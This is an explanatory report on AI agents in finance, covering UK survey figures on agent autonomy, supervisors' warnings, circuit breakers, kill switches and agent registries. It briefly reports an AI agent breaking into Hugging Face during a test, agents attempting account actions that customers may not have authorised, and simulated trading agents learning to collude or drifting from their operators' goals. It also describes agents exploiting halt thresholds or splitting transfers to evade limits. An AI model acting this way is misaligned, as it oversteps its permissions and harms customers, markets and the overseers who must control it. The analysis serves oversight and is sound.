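The survey was voluntary, and firms had until 31 July to reply, according to *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), a note by the law firm Burges Salmon. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies responded. Of these, 105 completed the full survey, which included the detailed questions about agents.

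| Freedom that a firm gives to at least some of its agents | Share of the 105 firms | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting decisions that people make | 80% | 84 |
| Carrying out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Broad autonomy to start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

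The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm can use several kinds of agent. The most common kinds help staff with office work or write code. Only 16% of firms used agents for automated messages to customers, though planned uses would raise that to 34%. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to in the coming year, for sensitive tasks such as making trades or starting payments.

The 2% figure represents only two of the 105 firms. Even if the sample had been random, the true share could be anywhere from well below 1% to about 7%. The firms also volunteered to describe themselves to their own regulators, so those with risky uses may have chosen not to take part.

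The British survey and one by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, may describe much the same practice in different words, although the Alliance's seems to show much more freedom. The Alliance found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms, or about 58% of all the firms, gave them autonomy, as the trade publication CIO Dive reported. If autonomy there includes acting within set rules, the British equivalent is the share of firms in at least one of the table's last three rows. That share is between 46% and 70%, depending on how many firms appear in more than one of those rows.

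Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* reports a global survey in which over half of financial firms were experimenting with agents, but only about 21% had moved beyond pilot projects. The law firm thinks most of the 21% are financial technology companies using agents for narrow, repetitive tasks.

### Shares of firms and shares of trades

All these percentages are shares of firms, and agents' share of trades or payments could be very different. Suppose 98 firms each make 1,000 trades a day by hand, while two large firms each make 100,000 through autonomous agents. Agents would then make about two thirds of the trades, although only 2% of firms use them. The percentages can also overstate the role of agents, because a bank whose only autonomous agent orders office supplies counts as much as one whose agents manage billions.

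JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, which are among the largest traders, say they still do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times article.

Broad autonomy may also be the wrong level to watch, since the mutual fund company's program in the flash crash and Knight Capital's faulty server both followed predefined rules. The survey's scale measures how much an agent can do without human approval, but the danger of a fire sale depends on how fast agents sell, how much they sell and whether they all sell together. An agent that can sell up to £10 million of shares under a fixed rule belongs in the table's second row, and a few hundred of them could cause a crash. The most useful figure for systemic risk is therefore the 9% ceiling on trading and payments.

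Firms' dependence on shared suppliers has grown faster than their agents' freedom. DIGIT reports that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems firms considered most important, up from 35% in 2024. The three largest providers accounted for 79% of firms' cloud and computing arrangements. According to 凤凰网, only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. If firms later give their agents more freedom, many of those agents may already share a model or a data centre.

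### What supervisors have seen

Bank and market supervisors can see more than a survey shows, but much of what they say about agents concerns the future. In June, Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Shoppers mainly used agents for recommendations and still made purchases themselves. In November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee also judged that agents had a limited role in the most important financial functions.

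Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in a speech in Milan on 16 November that American banks had reported agents trying to take actions in retail customers' accounts (Barr, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The banks could not always tell whether the customers had authorised them. Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026) points out that Barr did not say how many attempts there had been.

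The Hong Kong newspaper 信報, in *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026), called the attempted actions unauthorised. But Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) describes the difficulty as checking whether agents have permission, so some of them may have been doing what their users asked. A bank inconveniences its customer by blocking such an agent, but she may lose her savings if it lets in a fraudster's agent. Barr wants banks to obtain explicit consent for each specific action and to set technical limits on what agents can do.

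Supervisors have also seen simple automatic selling rules make price falls worse. For example, the Bank of England says that funds investing with borrowed money amplified recent falls in South Korean share prices. Suppose a fund has £100 of its investors' money, borrows another £100 and promises to hold shares worth twice its investors' stake. If shares fall by 10%, its £200 of shares is now worth £180 and the stake is £80, so it must sell £20 of shares to get back to £160. Every fund that has made this promise must sell after the same fall, and an AI agent managing one would have to sell too.

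### What supervisors fear

Barr described how AI agents that watch for better interest rates or signs of trouble might move deposits so fast that a bank run develops within minutes. No one has reported such a run.

Suppose a bank has £10 billion of deposits and £1.5 billion in cash, and customers decide to move £2 billion to a rival that pays more interest. If they move it over four weeks, the bank pays out £500 million a week and has time to sell assets or borrow. If their agents all move it within ten minutes, the bank is £500 million short. Deposit insurance would not prevent this, because insured customers also gain from a better rate. The bank could hold more cash, but cash usually earns less than loans, so it would probably pay all its depositors less interest, including those who don't use agents.

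In trading, the main fear is that agents will react to the same events in the same way. Breeden warned that this could amplify price swings, especially if the agents' goals have drifted from what their operators intended. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Barr made a similar point about traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data.

In November, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten liquidity, as Jakubowski reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). The evidence that trading agents can learn to collude comes from simulations such as those by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, and regulators have not yet reported a case in a real market.

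Surveys of concern about AI add little to this evidence. 87% of the people consulted for the Federal Reserve's latest stability report named AI as a notable risk to the financial system. The worries Reuters lists are cyberattacks, complicated borrowing by AI companies and a fall in share prices if AI profits disappoint, none of which requires agents to trade or move deposits.

### The limits of human approval

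Firms often keep control of an agent by having a person approve its actions. Breeden doubted that people could realistically approve everything agents do. If a careful check takes two minutes, one employee can make 240 checks in an eight-hour day. A bank whose agents prepare 10,000 payments a day would need about 42 employees to approve them, which could cancel much of the saving from using agents. The bank might instead check only large or unusual payments, as firms with conditional autonomy do.

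Approval is even less useful against systemic risk. Suppose agents at 50 firms propose selling shares after the same bad news, and an employee at each firm reviews the proposal. Each employee sees a sensible way to limit the firm's losses and approves it, without seeing the other 49 sales. Waiting for approval slows the selling, which may give buyers time to return, but a firm that waits could get a worse price than one that doesn't. Competition therefore gives firms a reason to remove the delay, even though it is the only part of the check that helps everybody.

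Breeden asks more broadly whether anyone can observe and contain what agents do across the whole system. After an incident, firms will need to know which agent started a transaction, whom it represented and what it had permission to do, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Financial Policy Committee found that questions about liability and compensation for such transactions remain open. Until they are settled, neither operators nor customers can be sure how much of the loss they would bear.

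### Is the Bank waiting too long?

British politicians and officials disagree about how urgent this is. In October 2025, Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time and that its job was to monitor developments, according to Les Commons's article *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In a January 2026 report, the committee accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

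The Bank disagreed in a letter the committee published on 16 April. It said it was running scenario analysis and simulations, and studying how AI was changing the financial system (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). It was also working with other countries' authorities on how agents might affect trading, and planned to test for herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

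The letter responds better to the criticism that the Bank is doing nothing than to the criticism that it is waiting. Simulations such as Project Logos may show what to regulate, but they do not yet restrict any agent. Waiting has some merit while so few firms let agents trade, because early rules would cost firms and their customers money to prevent a danger that may take another form. But if the Bank waits too long, depositors and investors could bear the cost of a crisis.

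The last three British surveys came out two years apart, which may be too infrequent for regulators to notice changes in time. Breeden said that the length of software task AI could complete was doubling every seven months in 2019 and about every four months by 2024. At the faster rate, the tasks would become 64 times longer between surveys. Firms adopt new abilities more slowly than developers create them, but agents could still gain much more control over trading before the next survey. A short, regular count of the trades and payments that agents make would give earlier warning at little cost.

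### Can practices for each firm protect the system?

In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board consulted on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly. Business Quarter reports that there are 12, covering areas such as management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. The board can't enforce them, so their effect depends on national regulators and firms. Britain's FCA published its own expectations for AI agents on 24 November. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

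Practices like these can prevent or limit the mistakes that start a crisis. Better testing would probably have saved Knight Capital. In the earlier example of a cascade, where each 1% fall in prices caused a further 0.8% fall, halving the initial 2% drop would halve the total from 10% to 5%. Reducing the further fall from 0.8% to 0.5% would cut the total to 4%, even with the full initial drop. But the size of the further fall depends on how all the agents respond, which no firm controls.

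Testing each agent separately can miss this problem. Suppose 50 firms each check what their agent would do if share prices fell by 5%. Each agent sells £20 million of shares and keeps its firm's loss within the limit, so every firm records a pass. In a real fall, the agents would sell £1 billion of shares between them, and prices would probably drop by much more than 5%.

Regulators could use the same tests to find the danger if they added up all the firms' answers and then asked the firms again, much as Danielsson and Uthemann propose. The Bank already has experience of exercises in which market participants respond to one another over several rounds, and Breeden said that AI makes them more important. Few firms would probably organise one themselves, because they would have to use staff time and reveal how their agents trade, while the whole market would benefit.

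From 18 March 2027, British financial firms must also report their most important outside suppliers in a common format, which should help regulators see how many depend on the same company. That would help with outages and faulty models, but less with fire sales if Kohli's simulation is right, because the agents' selling rules mattered much more in it than who supplied their models.

Breeden suggested that operators might build public aims into their agents' goals. For example, an agent could avoid selling into a falling market even if its operator did slightly worse as a result. An operator that did this alone would bear the extra loss while its rivals benefited from the steadier prices. Operators are therefore unlikely to do this voluntarily, and regulators would need to require it of all competing operators or pay them to do it.

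## Trading halts and kill switches: what their use has shown

A circuit breaker pauses or limits trading for everyone once prices cross a set threshold, so no operator loses out to rivals by holding back. A kill switch stops one agent, one firm's agents or a whole class of them. Stock markets have long used both. Their trading halts have sometimes calmed trading and sometimes made it worse.

### How the stops work

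The American market-wide breaker compares the S&P 500 index with its previous close. A fall of 7% stops all trading in shares and share options for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, and neither can start after 3:25 p.m.

Exchanges have changed the size of the price fall that triggers a market-wide trading halt several times since 1988, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review by the exchanges with advice from large trading firms. In 1997, a fall of 4.5% halted trading and a fall of about 7% then closed the market for the day. The industry considered these thresholds too strict, and the exchanges raised them to 10%, 20% and 30%. In the 2010 flash crash, the Dow index fell about 9% without triggering a market-wide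 halt, so the exchanges lowered the thresholds.

That crash also led to price bands for single shares, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market* (2019). The band is a range around a share's average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either way for a large company. If the average is $40, nobody can trade the share below $38 or above $42. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes on every exchange.

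A firm's own controls check its orders rather than the market's price. SEC Rule 15c3-5, which already applied to Knight Capital in 2012, requires brokers to block orders that exceed a credit or capital limit, or that look wrong in price or size, before they reach an exchange. European Union rules in force since 2018 also limit how many messages a trading program can send. Under these rules, a program that repeats a strategy too many times must switch off until staff restart it, and the firm must have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all its unfilled orders.

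A market-wide halt would not have saved Knight. It was buying some shares and selling others, so its trades were unlikely to push the index down the 7% that triggers a halt. A working limit on its orders could have stopped it within seconds, but such limits don't help when fifty firms each sell a permitted amount at the same moment. A kill switch can't undo completed trades, so a firm that uses one may still own billions of dollars of unwanted shares.

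### The four halts of March 2020

As covid spread in March 2020, the S&P 500 fell by 7% on four days within two weeks.

| Date | Time of the halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of each halt's end, and prices soon became less volatile. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But the exchanges had an interest in finding that their own rule worked, and nobody can observe how those four days would have gone without halts.

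Other research is mixed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that just after trading resumed, prices became more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices widened, but trading volume rose and buyers returned to the shares that had fallen most. The WFE, the international trade body for exchanges, found that selling pressure eased on average after the halts. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports that Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working before the halts and thinks it would probably have been fine without them.

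The halts took effect at different times in different markets. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had arrived after the halts began. CME, the futures exchange, had to stop trading by hand after hearing of each halt on a conference call. This took about a minute, and CME did not cancel any of the roughly 4,400 contracts traded in that time.

### Funds without reliable prices on 24 August 2015

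Price bands caused trouble on 24 August 2015, when American shares fell sharply at the opening. An exchange-traded fund owns many shares but itself trades like a single share. Dealers normally keep its price close to the value of those shares by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, nearly half of the shares held by such funds did not start trading on time on the New York Stock Exchange, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. A dealer who can't tell what the shares a fund owns are worth will offer less for the fund, to be safe.

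Price bands set off 1,278 halts that day, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded funds and similar products. The National Law Review's *SEC Calls for Enhanced Scrutiny of Exchange-traded Funds (ETFs)* cites SEC figures showing that 19.2% of these products fell by at least a fifth, compared with 4.7% of company shares.

The bands also slowed the recovery. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump*, reports that 60% of the halts came while prices were rising. Suppose panic selling pushes a fund worth $95 down to $70 for several minutes. A 10% band then prevents trades above about $77, so a rush of buyers causes another halt.

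The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) compares three funds that tracked the S&P 500. That morning, two stayed fairly close to the price of S&P 500 futures. Trading in the third stopped twice, and between the halts the gap between its buying and selling prices was more than 250 times its usual size. Investors who used options to protect themselves were also harmed, because options on halted funds went without firm prices for longer than other options, even after allowing for the halts themselves.

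### China's four-day breaker

China's market-wide circuit breaker took effect on 4 January 2016. A fall of 5% in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7% closed the market for the day. The index fell 5% that afternoon, and the market closed within seven minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January, the index fell 5% after 12 minutes of trading and reached 7% about a minute after trading resumed.

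The regulator suspended the breaker from the next day. Its spokesman said that the rule had done more harm than good but was not the main cause of the falls (Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout*, 2016). Investors had another reason to sell, because a six-month ban on sales by large shareholders was due to end on 8 January and some analysts expected those shareholders to sell more than 1 trillion yuan of shares (Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders*, 2017).

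Even so, the design repeated the American mistake of 1997. Once trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would stop everyone from trading until the next day. Under the current American rule, the market has to fall another six points to cause a second halt, which also lasts only 15 minutes.

### Why a coming halt can speed up a fall

Traders who expect a halt may sell early to avoid being locked in, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) shows how it can arise even when every investor is well informed and nobody panics.

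In the model, optimists borrow from pessimists to buy shares. Suppose optimists think a share is worth $100, pessimists think it is worth $90, and optimists own 80% of the wealth. The price is the average of the two values weighted by wealth, $98. If the market is about to close for the day, optimists can't risk holding shares bought with borrowed money, because bad news might ruin them before they could sell. They have to sell to the pessimists, who pay only $90. Traders foresee this, so optimists start selling as the price approaches the level that triggers a halt. The effect is strongest when pessimists own a small share of the wealth. If they owned 40% instead of 20%, the price would start at $96 and fall by $6 instead of $8.

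Regulators can therefore misjudge a threshold by testing it on prices from a period without a breaker. Those prices do not reflect the early selling that a breaker causes, so a threshold that looks safe may be too tight. In the model, a halt lasts for the rest of the day, as it did under China's 7% rule. A 15-minute halt locks investors in for less time, which should reduce the early selling.

A later version (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) tests the idea on American futures trading from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a circuit-breaker threshold, prices became more volatile, further falls became more likely and trading increased. Falling markets are often volatile anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of this the breaker caused. The paper also finds that a breaker can harm investors overall when it stops people from sharing risk, but can help them when much of the trading rests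 on mistaken beliefs.

Evidence from China is more direct but covers only four days. Jian, Zhu and colleagues found in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that sudden price jumps became more likely as the index neared a threshold. Traders wanted to trade more, while the supply of offers barely changed. This pattern did not appear during an earlier sharp fall in the index, when there was no breaker. However, ordinary volatility did not rise near the threshold, and the coming end of the selling ban may have made investors unusually nervous.

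The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect in March 2020. The index did not fall quickly to 13% after any of the 7% halts, and on 11 March its fall stopped at about 6%. But three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after heavy overnight losses, so there was little time for early selling. The halt on 18 March is a better test because prices had been falling for two hours. Just before it, the quantities on offer at the best prices were close to normal for most types of share, which suggests that any magnet effect that day was weak.

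### Who pays for a halt

People who urgently need to trade bear much of the burden of a trading halt. A fund that owes its investors money that afternoon can't sell the halted shares to pay them. It may have to sell something that still trades, such as government bonds, and so spread the fall in prices to another market. People who would have sold in a panic may gain from the halt, but nobody makes them compensate the fund.

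Halts also cost money to anyone who relies on the halted market to cover a risk. Suppose a dealer agrees to buy a client's shares in a fund for $100 each and plans to cover the risk by selling futures. If futures trading stops and the fund drops to $97, the dealer loses $3 a share. In March 2020, S&P 500 futures hit their overnight limit of a 5% fall while a fund that tracked the same index kept trading. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the trading firm Optiver, called for the two markets' rules to match. The futures exchange, CME, has since raised the limit to 7%. Dealers who expect such losses charge their clients more, so ordinary investors pay part of the cost.

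An exchange that halts alone loses business to those that stay open. Suppose it handles a fifth of all trading and earns $1 million an hour in fees during a crash. A 15-minute halt costs it $250,000, and prices still fall almost as far because sellers go elsewhere. If every exchange halts together, much of the trading is only postponed and no rival gains. Each exchange has little reason to halt alone but may well favour a rule that binds them all. Under the UTP Plan, an agreement among American exchanges, the exchange where a company is listed can stop trading in its shares everywhere, but crypto exchanges have no common rule like this.

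### Halts for AI agents

The same problems would arise if a circuit breaker applied to agents that move deposits or use cloud services, and a workable design has to specify more than the threshold that triggers it.

| | Bank deposits | Market orders | Cloud services |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Withdrawals over ten minutes, compared with the bank's cash | Combined selling, compared with offers to buy | Requests and repeat requests per second, compared with capacity |
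| Who could trigger the stop | The central bank or payment network | The exchange for everyone, or a broker for one firm | The provider |
| What happens to half-finished tasks | Accepted payments go through and the rest wait | Unfilled orders lapse and completed trades stand | Accepted jobs finish or save their progress |
| How agents might anticipate it | By withdrawing early | By selling early | By reserving spare servers early |

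A bank that decides on its own to stop withdrawals may convince customers that it is failing, so an outside body should probably set the rule for stopping them in advance. The simplest rule would count all withdrawals, whether or not an agent made them. For trading, platforms could use Kohli's privacy-preserving breaker to measure their agents' combined orders.

A fixed cut-off rewards whoever acts first. If the earlier bank, with £1.5 billion in cash and customers who want to move £2 billion, stops withdrawals once £1 billion has gone, every agent has reason to withdraw at the first hint of trouble. If the bank instead pays each customer 5% of their request every hour, £100 million leaves per hour. An agent gains little by being early, and the bank has 15 hours to raise the missing £500 million. Someone buying a house that day would still need an exemption, and agents might try to exploit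 it by splitting large transfers into small ones.

A kill switch is particularly dangerous when it stops an agent partway through a task, for example after it has paid pounds for euros that have not yet arrived, or bought shares but not yet sold the futures meant to protect them. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of an advisory group worried that a kill switch could also block payments across the financial system. For an ordinary fault, the switch could let an agent finish its current task and refuse new ones. If a criminal controls the agent, letting it finish may cause the harm, so the switch also needs a setting that cuts off the agent's access at once.

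Restarting needs as much care as stopping. If 10,000 agents repeat their requests to a cloud service the second it returns, they may overload it again. Having each agent wait a random time of up to a minute would spread the requests out to about 170 a second. The provider can refuse requests from agents that ignore the delay, so this rule is easier to enforce than an agreement among operators.

Agents might also exploit a published threshold, as some investors in China do. Chinese exchanges limit how far a single share can rise in a day. VoxChina's *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* describes large investors who buy heavily on the day a share reaches that limit. Their buying speeds up the rise, and the price later falls back. Keeping the threshold secret would make this harder, but operators could not then plan for a halt. Slowing all orders gradually as selling grows may work better,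 because agents would have no single cutoff to rush to beat.

### Automatic thresholds or human judgement

Speed is the clearest argument for automatic thresholds. On 16 March 2020, the breaker stopped trading one second after the market opened. CME needed about a minute, even though its staff were already on the call. Agents can send many orders in that time. They can also trade while few people are watching. New overnight trading in American shares, which the SEC has published plans for, was due to start on 6 December 2026.

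A published rule also protects officials from pressure and avoids the alarm that a surprise halt might cause. In 2020, several members of the industry group reviewing the circuit breaker at first doubted that a halt minutes after the opening made sense. They changed their minds as more halts occurred and traders got used to them.

Automatic rules act on whatever they measure, which is a weakness because a price can fall 7% for good reason. Chen wants regulators to look for direct signs that trading has become disorderly. Software could measure some of these signs, such as the disappearance of buyers in 2010, but people are better placed to notice that a halt would delay wages or that the rule is doing harm. China's regulator took only four days to decide that its rule was doing harm. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that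 Breeden has raised the possibility of market-wide breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models. A decision to switch off a model that thousands of firms use could hardly be based on one number.

Automatic halts and halts ordered by officials can work together if the automatic pause is short. The futures market's five-second pause in 2010 was enough for buyers to return. An automatic pause for agents could last a few minutes, and trading would then resume unless a named official extended the pause. Officials acting alone might wait too long, because people harmed by a needless halt complain at once, while it is much harder to show that an earlier halt would have prevented a crash.

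## Registries and audit trails: knowing whose agent acted

A kill switch is of little use to people who can't tell whose agent is causing the trouble. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face contained the attack, but the traffic gave it no standard way to identify OpenAI. OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its tests. The source became clear only when the two investigations connected, according to Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*

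An agent registry links each agent to an identity, a responsible operator and its permissions. An audit trail records what someone did and when. The financial industry has built similar systems for firms and ordinary trading programs, and the largest American one led to a long dispute over who should pay.

### What to record

Suppose the fifty shops' agents are flooding the payment network again. The network first needs to reach someone who can switch them off, and a postal address won't help if the operator's office is closed. Afterwards, the network and the café owner will want to know which shops' agents took part and what their operators had allowed them to do. A regulator might have spotted the danger earlier if it had known that forty of the fifty agents ran on the same software.

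| Use | What the registry must record | How soon someone needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Settling a dispute | The operator, the agent's permissions and a link to its actions | Days or weeks |
| Spotting monoculture | The model, its version and its provider | Every few months |
| Stopping an agent | A contact who can switch it off at any hour | Seconds or minutes |

Operators and their customers gain directly from settling disputes, so they have reason to pay for records that help settle them. Spotting monoculture protects the whole market, so each operator can leave that work to the others.

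### Identifiers for agents

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed attaching identifiers to some of an agent's actions, such as purchases, to link those actions to the agent, its user, its developer and the company running it. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues described what such an identifier might contain. It would refer to one running copy of a system, because two copies of the same model can have different users and behave differently. It would also link to a description of the system, a list of past incidents, and the identifiers of any agents that created the system or were created by it.

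These links matter when an agent divides its work among other agents. In one example from Chan and colleagues, a fraudster's agent creates several others, on different companies' systems, to make scam calls. The phone company records each caller's identifier, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably trace internet addresses instead, so identifiers would mainly save time.

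*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats identifiers as part of a larger set of tools. Identity binding ties an agent to a person or company that can be held legally accountable. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it for a court case. Certification lets an auditor vouch for some property of the agent, such as which tools it can use. An agent channel gives agents a separate way into a website or payment service, which the provider could close during an incident while people kept using the normal one.

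Certification can fail if nobody checks the certifier. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often skipped the checks it claimed to make. One study found that sites TRUSTe had certified were less trustworthy than those it had not.

Identifiers are also slow to catch on, because the first operator to adopt one gains nothing until shops and banks recognise it. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests that services could limit the number of requests from agents without identifiers instead of blocking them. Donnat, in *Governing AI Economic Agency*, would make access to payments, computing power and other infrastructure depend on verified facts about the agent. An operator would then pay for identification to stay in business, whether or not it cared about stability. Donnat adds that these conditions must be coordinated, because an agent that can earn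 money, spend it and rent more computers is riskier than one that can do only one of these.

### Codes for firms and algorithms

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, regulators struggled to add up what its many subsidiaries owed, partly because different records used different names for the same company. Governments responded by backing the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that identifies a company or fund in any country. A public database lists each holder's name, address and, often, parent company. Holders pay a modest yearly fee to keep their entries current. The code spread widely once regulators made it a condition of trading. Since 2018, EU investment firms have had to refuse trades for a client company that should have a code but doesn't.

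The code identifies a firm but not its agents, and most private individuals can't get one. European rules also require a firm to record which person or algorithm decided on a trade and which one carried it out. Germany began requiring labels on algorithmic orders in 2014, and the EU followed in 2018. A language-model agent that chose trades for a bank would probably need a label too.

These labels help to settle a dispute at one bank, but each firm makes up its own. If two banks run the same program, it has a different label at each, so a regulator can't tell from the labels that both banks depend on it. That makes the labels nearly useless for spotting monoculture. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) calls such codes local identifiers, because they distinguish systems only within one domain.

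### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail 20 days after the flash crash of May 2010. It tracks each order for American shares and share options from its start through any change or cancellation to the final trade (Federal Register, 2026). It therefore includes the unfilled orders that were missing from the data Kirilenko and colleagues used. But it does not cover futures, so it would have missed the E-mini orders with which the flash crash began.

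The system works too slowly to stop an agent, because brokers normally report each day's orders by the next morning. The order of events can also be uncertain. Rules that the SEC proposed in November 2026 would allow most firms' clocks to be wrong by up to 50 milliseconds, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Two firms' clocks could then differ by a tenth of a second. At the height of the flash crash, high-frequency traders traded about 190 contracts in that time.

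Exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, had to build the system together. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved their plan in 2016, and the system began operating in 2020. In *American Securities Association v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, appeals court judge Brasher (2025) compared the system's cost with the SEC's estimates.

| | SEC estimate in 2016 | Actual cost |
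|---|---|---|
| Building the system | $37.5 million to $65 million | $518 million by the end of 2022 |
| Running it for a year | $36.5 million to $55 million | Nearly $200 million in 2023 |

By August 2025 the yearly bill had reached $250 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Market Surveillance Tool in Jeopardy After Citadel Win* (2025).

### The fight over funding

In 2023 the SEC approved a formula that split the audit trail's cost for each trade equally among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange or FINRA. It also let the exchanges pass their third on to brokers, who could then be paying the full cost. Brokers had no vote on the committee that ran the system. A brokers' trade association and the trading firm Citadel Securities sued.

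The Eleventh Circuit struck down the SEC's funding formula for the Consolidated Audit Trail in July 2025. Judge Brasher found that the SEC had not justified letting exchanges avoid a cost they were supposed to share, and had relied on estimates from 2016 although it knew the real costs were several times higher. The ruling left the audit trail itself in place (Sidley, *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC's 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2025).

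The court also described a "classic free-rider problem" in the formula. Suppose the exchanges could save $9 million a year by dropping data that regulators rarely use. If they bear a third of the cost, they keep $3 million of the saving, but if they pass on the whole cost, they keep nothing and have little reason to make the cut. Free riding may therefore lead exchanges to spend too much on an audit trail, whereas it leads operators to spend too little on safeguards.

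In March 2026 the SEC approved nearly the same formula again. Exchanges could no longer pass on their third directly, but the order did not rule out recovering it by raising other fees. The same two challengers went back to court. The SEC had defended the formula by arguing that a trade has three main parties: a buyer, a seller and a market regulator. SIFMA, supporting the challenge, replied in its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026) that the number of parties has nothing to do with who causes the cost. It argued that the cost depends on what data the SEC and the exchanges choose to collect. SIFMA represents brokers, so it has an interest in the answer, but its point about control is strong.

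The SEC's chair then asked staff to consider funding the system with money from Congress or fees on trades, according to Markets Media's *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should Be Made to CAT*. In November 2026 the SEC proposed to own and run the system with money from Congress, and it is taking comments until 25 January 2027. Legis1 reports that Citadel, which had sued over the formula, and exchanges such as Nasdaq and Cboe, which were supposed to pay a third, had all supported funding from Congress. They could easily agree on it because none of them would have to pay for the central system.

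Investors may still end up paying. A small fee on share sales normally offsets the SEC's budget, and brokers usually pass it on to their customers. SIFMA's brief puts the expected cost of the audit trail at about $150 million a year. Americans trade roughly 4 trillion shares a year, so that comes to less than half a cent per 100 shares. Few investors would notice the charge, so it is easy to collect, but almost nobody has a reason to check whether the money is well spent.

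Sixteen years after the flash crash, the system works, but nobody has settled who should pay for it. A registry of agents would raise the same question, and it would also have to cover operators that no financial regulator supervises.

### Agent identity in 2026

Companies have made the most progress on proving that an agent has permission to buy something. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses digitally signed permissions, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps a shop distinguish an approved agent from a malicious bot. Payment companies earn money when purchases go through, so they have reason to build these systems at their own expense. They have much less reason to count how many agents share a model. Hammond and colleagues predicted this pattern.

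Other systems run on blockchains, shared databases that no single company controls. x402, a payment method from the crypto company Coinbase, lets an agent pay for a single piece of data without opening an account. ERC-8004 is a standard for registries in which agents can be listed, rated and checked. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* cites two studies of these registries. One found that many entries were placeholders for inactive agents, and the other found that most of the useful evidence concerned a small number of agents. A registry that is cheap to join and has few checks may list many agents but provide little information about them.

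The American standards agency NIST began work on agent standards in early 2026, including how to identify agents and control what they may do. The United States, Britain and the EU all appear to lack a general legal duty to register agents. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of certain high-risk AI systems, but the database lists types of system, not each running agent. Banks may therefore continue to face agents whose permission they can't verify, a problem American banks have already reported.

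### One purchase, from permission to dispute

Suppose Maya asks a shopping agent to buy running shoes in size 6 for less than £90 by Friday. Her phone turns the request into a permission and signs it with a key that only the phone holds. The agent finds a shop, which checks the agent's own signature against a public list. The shop then signs an offer that states the shoe, the size and the price of £84. The agent checks the offer against Maya's permission and accepts. Maya's card company gives the agent a substitute card number that works only within the limits she set, and her bank approves the payment.

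A pair in size 7 arrives, and Maya disputes the payment. Her bank can now compare the records.

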